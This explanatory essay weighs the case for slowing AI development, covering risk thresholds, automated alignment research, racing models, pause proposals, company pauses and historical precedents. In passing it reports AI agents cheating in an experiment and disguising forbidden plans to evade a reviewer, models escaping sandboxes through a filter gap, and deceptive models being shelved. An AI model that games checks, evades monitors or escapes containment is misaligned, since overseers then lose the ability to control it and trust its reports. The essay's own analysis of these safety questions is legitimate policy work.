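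The comparison also understates the difference in one respect, since most accidents that damage a reactor's core kill few people or none. Some regulators set much tighter limits for accidents that would kill many people at once. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites allow a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills at least ten people, but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills at least a hundred. The limit becomes a hundred times stricter with each tenfold rise in deaths, so extending the rule to eight billion deaths would allow a yearly chance of about 1 in 60 billion trillion. As with the colliders, the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger than that. A limit for AI therefore can't simply copy the rules for smaller disasters.

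### Who should have to prove what?

Most consumer products can be sold without permission, and officials have to show that one is harmful before they can withdraw it, but a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Waiting for proof of harm can't prevent extinction, because nobody would be alive to act on the proof. Courts would also be too late, but Tan thinks legal liability could still deter reckless companies, because the failures that might kill everyone could also cause smaller disasters that courts could punish.

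Requiring developers to prove with certainty that superintelligence is safe would amount to a ban. The drug system works because regulators accept good evidence from trials on a limited number of people, but no such trial can test whether a technology would cause human extinction.

The burden of proof could instead depend on what each side wants. In the one-year test example, a developer who wanted to deploy immediately would have to show that the chance of disaster was below about 1%. If the risk were 5%, someone who wanted the delay would have to show that the test was likely to catch at least 19% of unsafe systems. Developers have most of the evidence on both points, because only they can study an unreleased system freely. If outsiders had to prove the danger, a developer could avoid restrictions by not looking for it.

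## Would slowing down lower the risk?

When people proposed a pause in AI development in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" By September 2026 he thought there was a good answer. Premise 5 of the case for caution, that the pace of development affects the chance of extinction, depends largely on whether he is right, because a delay that nobody uses only postpones the danger.

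### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave researchers even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment. He calls present models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of serious deception or hacking, so they seemed to him too simple to teach researchers much about alignment.

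Some recent findings support him. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which researchers could hardly have learned from the chatbots of 2023. Researchers also learned about teams from the attack on Hugging Face, which did relatively little damage. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

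Governments could use the time too. In his essay on AI policy, Amodei points out that four years ago models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Few legislatures work that fast. That was already a reason to slow down in 2023, when officials could have spent a year hiring inspectors and learning how to test models. Amodei's verdict on the earlier proposal is fair with regard to alignment research, but he overlooks what governments could have done.

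### Safety research done by AI

How much a year of delay improves safety depends on how much safety research gets done in that year. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising directions for alignment research than people to pursue them. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* adds that making AI safe may take a lot of work in a short time, and that people are slow and few. If AI systems could do this research, even a short delay might be valuable.

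Wen and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. A score of 1 meant the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

A larger experiment in August 2026 covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned five agents to each kind. Each agent had up to two days to read earlier research, propose a training method, try it on a small model for about half an hour, look at the score and try again. The agents never saw the test questions. The team rejected any method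 that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents reduced all ten alignment failures. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't targeted and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

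The comparison is unfair to the human researchers, because they had at most eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. For anyone planning how to use an extra year, it matters more that the agents' methods worked and were cheap to find than that they beat the humans' methods.

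In a test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. If weaker models can reliably align stronger ones, developers might be able to repeat the process with each new generation.

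But in all this work, the agents had a score to aim at. Nobody has a test for a failure that hasn't appeared yet, and some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. One machine could run about 17,500 half-hour experiments in a year, but only about 180 two-day ones. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. This is one of the better arguments for slowing down, because extra time helps long experiments most.

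Choosing what to work on is also hard to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did little better than chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026), and they did no better.

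These scores may understate what models can do. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and believed that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed their differences. Because the test used so few pairs, each model's score could also be off by about ten percentage points. Still, the test gives no reason to let AI systems decide which safety research deserves the extra time.

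*Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes the danger that people fail to recognise bad research from the danger that an AI is scheming, or only pretending to share its makers' aims. In Chen's experiment, the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in case it scored higher by chance. In eight of the 39, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. The monitor caught those attempts, but Chen and colleagues warn that an AI that pursued a high score more aggressively might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs. One of the best uses of a delay may therefore be to let people check the research that AIs have done.

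### How fast is AI improving itself?

Recursive self-improvement would leave less time for these checks. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation halves the time needed to build the next. The following generations would take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on, and any number of them would fit into two years. If safety checks take 3 months, the fourth generation would arrive before people had finished checking the third. In practice, progress would run into limits, but people would find it hard to keep up with even a few steps like these.

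*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* argues that such a burst is more plausible because better algorithms already account for much of AI's progress. AI researchers could improve algorithms without waiting for new chip factories, but they would still need computers to test their ideas. For example, if a team spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments, an AI that writes code instantly would only double its speed.

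Amodei writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation. He says this is starting to happen across the industry. OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration*, in September. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' research judgement with that of human experts, cites OpenAI's account.

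In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei points out that self-improvement can mean anything from using AI to make chips' calculations more efficient to an AI building its successor without any human involvement. He says no AI can yet build its successor without people, but that one may be able to soon.

AI still has important weaknesses as a researcher. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reported in November that agents can't yet do open-ended research, and the low scores on TASTE suggest models are bad at judging which projects are worth doing. But Chen's agents did well when every experiment gave them a score to improve, and capabilities research often provides such a score.

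Amodei could therefore be right even if AI has these weaknesses. An AI that is bad at choosing projects can still speed up people who are good at it, by writing their code and running their experiments. AI companies know their own work best, but they have reasons to impress investors, so outsiders can't easily tell how large the speed-up is.

This uncertainty is a reason to prepare limits on self-improvement before anyone is sure they are needed. A limit will do little harm if AI isn't speeding up its own development much, but if it is, waiting for proof could use up most of the time in which a limit would help. The limit would have to be drafted carefully so that it doesn't hinder safety researchers, who rely on the same AI tools.

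### When the leader slows down

A company that slows down alone may be overtaken. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its s is the chance that its AI is safe. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

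Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth almost s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to cut its safety further as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which means that

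s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that satisfies this condition, up to 1. It can therefore afford more safety if it has a longer lead, and less if the teams are more hostile. With n teams, the average lead is μ/(n + 1), so leads shrink as more teams join. Averaging over all possible leads gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity, e | Capabilities differ little (μ = 1) | Capabilities differ more (μ = 4) |
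|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 42% | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 67% | 27% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 45% |

The main result is that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Knowing teams' capabilities can increase it too, because teams that know the race is close cut their precautions. In the second row, with μ = 1, the chance of disaster would be 50% instead of 67% if neither team knew anyone's capability, including its own. But the model doesn't include agreements. Inspectors who can confirm that a rival is keeping its promises might make everyone safer, even if learning about the rival's strength doesn't.

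In this model, a leader that slows down uses its lead to work on safety. Bostrom considers this a relatively attractive kind of pause because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. His group also estimated that a rule keeping each new model out of AI research for its first 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of that research by only about two months.

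Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full stop to AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also argues that AI doesn't carry a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on how people build and govern it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his view that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. He compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country with its deterrent.

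The comparison with missiles is only partly reassuring. A country with 1,000 missiles can still deter one with 1,500, but a lead of a few months in AI might be decisive if the systems can improve themselves quickly. ABC News also lists competition between companies, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

Häggström thinks Amodei's proposals don't go nearly far enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he imagines someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He compares Amodei's first proposal to slowing down to 50 when the driver needs to stop. A car at 50 can brake in less than a third of the distance it needs at 90, but this helps only if the driver can see some way ahead. In the same way, a slower pace of AI development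 is enough only if tests can reveal a dangerous AI before it does irreversible harm.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is an overhang, a stock of unused computing power and better algorithms that builds up while AI development is paused. Suppose companies stop training more capable models for four years, and each year their computing power doubles and better algorithms double what each chip can do. The first model after the pause could then use 256 times as much effective computing power as the last one before it. People would face a sudden jump without having learned from the models in between. In an extreme case, home computers could by then run dangerous models, and governments could no longer control them.

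Companies that couldn't use new chips would probably buy fewer, though, and a government could restrict chips as well as training. Pacing would avoid much of the problem, because developers would still build the models in between, but more slowly.

Other dangers would also continue during a pause. Criminals could keep misusing existing AI systems, and a more advanced AI might have helped to stop them or to prevent a pandemic. The risk of extinction from these other dangers is probably small. It is about 0.07% a year on Ord's estimates, so a one-year pause that lowered the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points would more than make up for it. The deaths from ordinary diseases that better medicine might have prevented are a stronger reason not to pause, especially on the person-affecting view.

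Enforcing a pause could concentrate power. Governments would need to monitor data centres closely, and Bostrom fears that a strong system of control could push the world in a totalitarian direction. If the rules exempted national security, AI development might move from companies to armed forces, where there would be less public oversight and a greater risk that a few people would use AI to seize power. An effective international ban without exemptions would avoid some of these problems, but it would be more likely to become permanent because development could not continue anywhere.

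A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, people might prefer to wait a little longer. The people in charge usually wouldn't be very old or very sick, so they would have less reason to hurry than many others.

A pause that came too early could raise the risk. If nothing bad happened, people might conclude that the pause had been pointless and refuse another one later, when it would be useful. Campaigns for a pause could also provoke AI companies into playing down the risks.

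Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures are, and preventing one can make another more likely. Loose rules would let work continue in secret or in less cooperative countries, while strict ones would give more power to whoever enforced them. He also notes that a failed campaign might do some good, such as attracting more money to safety research. His list is a better reason to design a pause carefully than to rule one out.

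### Changing the order of inventions

A slowdown can be selective. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, so that the protection is ready before the danger arrives. Suppose dangerous AI is six years away and a reliable way to check an AI's motives is eight years away. If all AI research were delayed by three years, the dangerous AI would still arrive first. The check would arrive first if only the dangerous AI were delayed by three years, or if the check were developed three years sooner.

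Amodei makes a similar argument for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He hopes researchers can build something like a highly accurate MRI scanner for AI, but AI itself is further ahead than interpretability and advancing quickly, so he wants interpretability research to move fast too. The same reasoning favours building disease detectors and vaccine factories before AI makes it much easier to design a virus. A country can build these defences without waiting for its rivals to agree, and it would benefit from them even if dangerous AI never arrived.

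It isn't always clear which research lowers the risk. Methods that make a model follow instructions make it safer to use, but they also make it easier to sell, which helps to pay for more capable models. Researchers can study some dangers only in models capable enough to show them. AI systems that do safety research can also do capabilities research. Even so, a company can change the order in which safety and capabilities research advance by deciding how much computing power and how many staff to assign to each.

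### When a delay would help

A delay lowers the risk if the safety gained outweighs the danger of letting a more careless developer get ahead. To compare the two, let

- p₀ be the chance of extinction if a careful developer launches superintelligence now
- p₁ be the chance if it launches after the delay
- r be the chance if a careless rival launches first
- q be the chance that the delay lets the rival do so
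- b be the chance of extinction from other causes during the delay

For small values of b, the delay helps when

(1 − q)p₁ + qr + b < p₀

Suppose p₀ is 10% and b is 0.1%. The table shows how high q can be before the delay does more harm than good:

| Risk after the delay, p₁ | If the rival's risk, r, is 20% | If r is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 28% | 9% |
| 9% | 8% | 2% |

These figures are invented, but they show why people who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree about slowing down. A productive delay can be worth a substantial chance of losing the lead, but an unproductive one may not be worth even a small chance, particularly if the rival is reckless.

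People can change most of these numbers. An agreement that also slows rivals makes it less likely that a careless one gets ahead. Publishing safety methods may make a rival's AI less dangerous, which is part of what Amodei hopes to achieve by encouraging companies to compete on safety. Setting aside researchers and computing power for safety gets more safety work done during the delay. The delay should also have clear conditions for ending, and should not let unused computing power build up and then cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

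Premise 5 is therefore true, but slower development isn't always safer. The least certain number is p₁, because it depends on how much researchers can learn in the extra time. AI agents can already reduce failures that people know how to measure. Nobody yet knows how much reducing those failures lowers the chance of failures people can't measure, which may be the ones most likely to cause extinction.

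## What pace has been proposed, and what has been done?

Proposals for the pace of AI development range from a worldwide ban enforced by air strikes to no legal limit. Nearly all slowdowns so far have been voluntary, and most have lasted days or weeks.

### Stop until it is safe

Yudkowsky and Soares propose the strictest limits. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest a treaty under which nobody could run more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring by international inspectors. Governments would also ban publishing research that makes AI more powerful or efficient. If a country built a secret data centre and ignored every warning, the others would have to be willing to bomb it.

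They set the limit so low because nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence needs, and better methods keep reducing the amount. Eight such chips could do about 10²³ calculations in a year, so they would take about a century to reach 10²⁵, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Any company that wanted to train a modern chatbot would therefore need the inspectors' permission.

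Supporters of such a treaty accept that it would mean giving up useful AI, cost investors money and end America's lead. They also accept that inspections might leak secrets and governments might abuse their new powers, but they think racing to superintelligence is more dangerous than all of this.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked for much less. It called on all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, within months. Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought six months was far too little.

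The institute's statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but not less capable AI. Instead of lasting for a fixed period, the ban would stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and control and strong public support. Scientists could hardly agree that a superintelligence is controllable before anyone has one to study, so the ban might never end unless they accepted evidence from weaker systems.

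Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful management would be enough for a superintelligence.

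### Slow down together

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They want this support because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Stan (2026) reported the letter on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number of signatures later rose to 1,171.

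Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, accept part of the letter's case. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it less clear how much automation will speed up AI development. They therefore favour policies that governments would be unlikely to regret whatever the answer.

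Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. In June he called for independent tests of AI models and government power to block dangerous ones. According to Quartz (2026), these measures would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists automated AI research among the dangers he wanted the tests to cover. Even if a model passed every test, the next one could still arrive too soon for anyone to prepare.

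In September, Amodei proposed three steps to deal with speed directly:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its promises, its training methods and its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

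He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. ABC News reports that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second step needs government help because competition law may forbid rival companies from agreeing to slow down.

The third step could begin with a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Amodei expects countries to find it harder to agree on testing models before release, and hardest to agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. Of these agreements, the speed limit would do the most to prevent a sudden loss of control.

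Altman called the idea of embedded evaluators "great" and said OpenAI would adopt it too. Musk also said AI development needed to slow down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had already talked with his staff about a voluntary pause that rival companies would join. No joint pause has followed.

### A speed limit in law

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists five principles for legislation that Amodei set out on 30 November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) explains that by pacing he means blocking the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements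 in safety. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Companies that obeyed it would still have to pay for harm caused by their carelessness.

The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Meanwhile, Anthropic will observe a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors.

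Häggström finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He compares Amodei to a driver in fog, and now thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, not to 50. If six more generations of AI separate us from the point of no return, and all progress stops during each 14-day wait, the offer would delay that point by 84 days.

Even that may be too high, because researchers would keep making progress with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37.

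Suppose the new model makes research go twice as fast as it would without AI, and the old one makes it go 1.8 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do 108 days' worth of unaided work instead of 120. They can make up the difference in six days with the new model, so the wait sets them back six days. If the new model quadrupled the speed of research and the old one only doubled it, the same wait would set them back 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is also when people most need time to study it. But a company could avoid the rule by making many small improvements, unless the agency counted them together.

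If Gould and Bostock are right, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so the agency would have to use its power to extend the wait. The wait would still guarantee safety researchers time with each new model. They could run seven two-day experiments in a row in 14 days, or 30 in 60 days.

### Six weeks, and the case for stopping alone

Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead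 over Chinese rivals is seldom longer than six to 12 months.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the pause slows Anthropic down. In the discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished the first stage of training some new models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another expected an employee to expose the company if the pause were fake. Evaluators working inside the company could settle such questions if they were free to publish what they found.

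Häggström's more fundamental objection is that Anthropic makes its longer pauses conditional on what its competitors do. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. He, Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, support a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The blogger Scott Alexander started the debate over SURA with an essay against it.

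One reader of the discussion about Anthropic's delay offered figures that help to explain the disagreement. In the reader's example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds superintelligence first, and 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance is 70%. Stopping alone would lower that to 60%, unless stopping persuaded governments to restrain everybody. If such restraint would raise the chance to 95%, Anthropic should stop if doing so has more than about a 29% chance of persuading them. If Anthropic were otherwise certain to be first, that threshold would be about 57%.

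So the case for stopping alone depends on how much doing so would influence others. The case is stronger if Anthropic isn't much safer than its rivals or is unlikely to beat them. Mowshowitz adds that by trying to lead the field, Anthropic encourages other companies to race, as well as to copy its safety practices. Amodei admits this tension but says a leading company has more influence over the others.

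### Keep going

The White House opposes new limits on how fast AI is developed. Its 2025 AI plan treats American dominance of the technology as a matter of national security, and in September 2026 Trump promised not to "stifle" AI, which he says will matter more than the Industrial Revolution. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump's terms for the industry are that it press ahead, sound optimistic and police itself.

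David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, argued in August 2025 that pessimists had been wrong to predict a sudden take-off in which one model improved itself and left the rest behind. He said the leading models remained close in ability. By Amodei's account they still are, but they could all be improving quickly. METR, the testing organisation, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought much of the acceleration came from using AI to help with the work.

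Accelerationists go further and see delay as the main danger. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argues that people will die if AI is slowed, and that preventing AI that could have saved them is "a form of murder". This argument is strongest for medical AI and weakest for the systems the proposed speed limit covers. A hospital could keep using an AI to find drugs while the developer waited 60 days before using a newer model to build the next one. But the most capable general models may also be the best at medical research, so a long enough delay would eventually lead to preventable deaths.

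| Proposal | What it would limit | For how long | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | More than eight top chips of 2024 without monitoring | Indefinitely | Governments, by force if necessary |
| 2023 pause letter | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Companies, or governments if they refused |
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Until scientists and the public agree | Governments |
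| Amodei's proposed law | Using new models to improve later ones; unsafe models | 60 to 90 days at first; until safety catches up | A government agency |
| Anthropic's own rule | Using new models to improve later ones | 14 days | Anthropic |
| White House policy | Nothing | | Companies police themselves |

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI has interrupted its most advanced work twice. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where developers train and test models.

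The second pause followed another escape on 20 September. An agent assigned to look up information found a gap in the filter on internet address look-ups and used it to reach a public chatbot outside. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, says monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models, abandoned that training run, and planned a new one with more safety measures. ChatGPT and other public products continued as normal. OpenAI said it might pause again as its models became more capable.

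The second pause lasted until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. As a more lasting measure, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before they continue it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. OpenAI currently judges its own documents, but if regulators had to approve them, a company that couldn't explain why its training was safe would have to stop.

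Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short in alignment tests, showing more deception and more trouble keeping to its assigned tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Withholding a model from release protects customers but doesn't necessarily slow research. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That might be the worst outcome for anyone worried about AI self-improvement, because the public would lose the benefits while the models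 kept speeding up AI research. Anthropic has said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It has paused general releases and delayed the full internal use of one frontier model.

### Washington and Beijing

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Seventeen months earlier, he had revoked Joe Biden's order, which placed requirements on developers (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules the same week as Trump's new order. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the plan's "reverse federalism", which would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones.

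The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
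- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks welcomed it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". None of the four layers limits how fast a company can build more capable AI.

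The layers are still useful, because Amodei's speed limit would need the same auditors, but a company can ignore them. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. The people who gave the warnings were right, but they couldn't make anyone act on them.

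A long pause will also be harder to justify for a company that has promised its shareholders growth, although a serious accident would harm them too. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could make "confident safety decisions".

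During a state visit in September 2026, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this but also wants tighter controls on chip exports. He supports three bills in Congress that he hopes would restrain China and so make it less risky for American companies to slow down. China might take the bills as evidence that America wants safety limits only for its rivals, which would make it harder to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of AI development.

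### How biologists paused their own research

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or genes for antibiotic resistance, might escape and infect people. According to Berg, all researchers observed the pause.

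About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace it. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that increased with the danger, but that a few experiments should wait. The riskiest experiments they allowed would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside. The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as experiments showed less danger than scientists had feared.

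Restraint was fairly easy for the biologists. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public grants, so funding agencies could enforce the guidelines. Nobody was yet selling a product made this way. The pause before the meeting lasted only about seven months, and scientists had a practical way to make their experiments safer.

There are even fewer frontier AI companies, and some of their own scientists are warning of the dangers, as Berg did. Amodei's plan to demand more safety as models become more capable resembles the graded precautions of Asilomar. But AI companies depend on investors and customers instead of grants. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. And no one has found a frontier AI that, like the weakened bacteria, reliably can't cause harm if it escapes.

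### Why rivals agreed to stop some nuclear tests

Nuclear test bans are a closer comparison, because they restrained governments that distrusted each other. The Castle Bravo test of 1954 dropped radioactive fallout on Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists later found fallout from tests in children's teeth. Public anger grew, and in late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within a few months had carried out dozens of tests, including the largest explosion ever made. This suggests that a country can quickly make up for lost time if it keeps preparing during a pause.

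The three countries signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned tests in the air, in space and under water. Each could detect violations from a distance, partly by collecting radioactive dust from the air. They left out underground tests because inspectors might be needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake, and they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. The omission also made the treaty easier to accept, since both superpowers could go on developing new weapons underground. The world's stock of warheads roughly doubled over the next 23 years. France and China refused to sign, and kept testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

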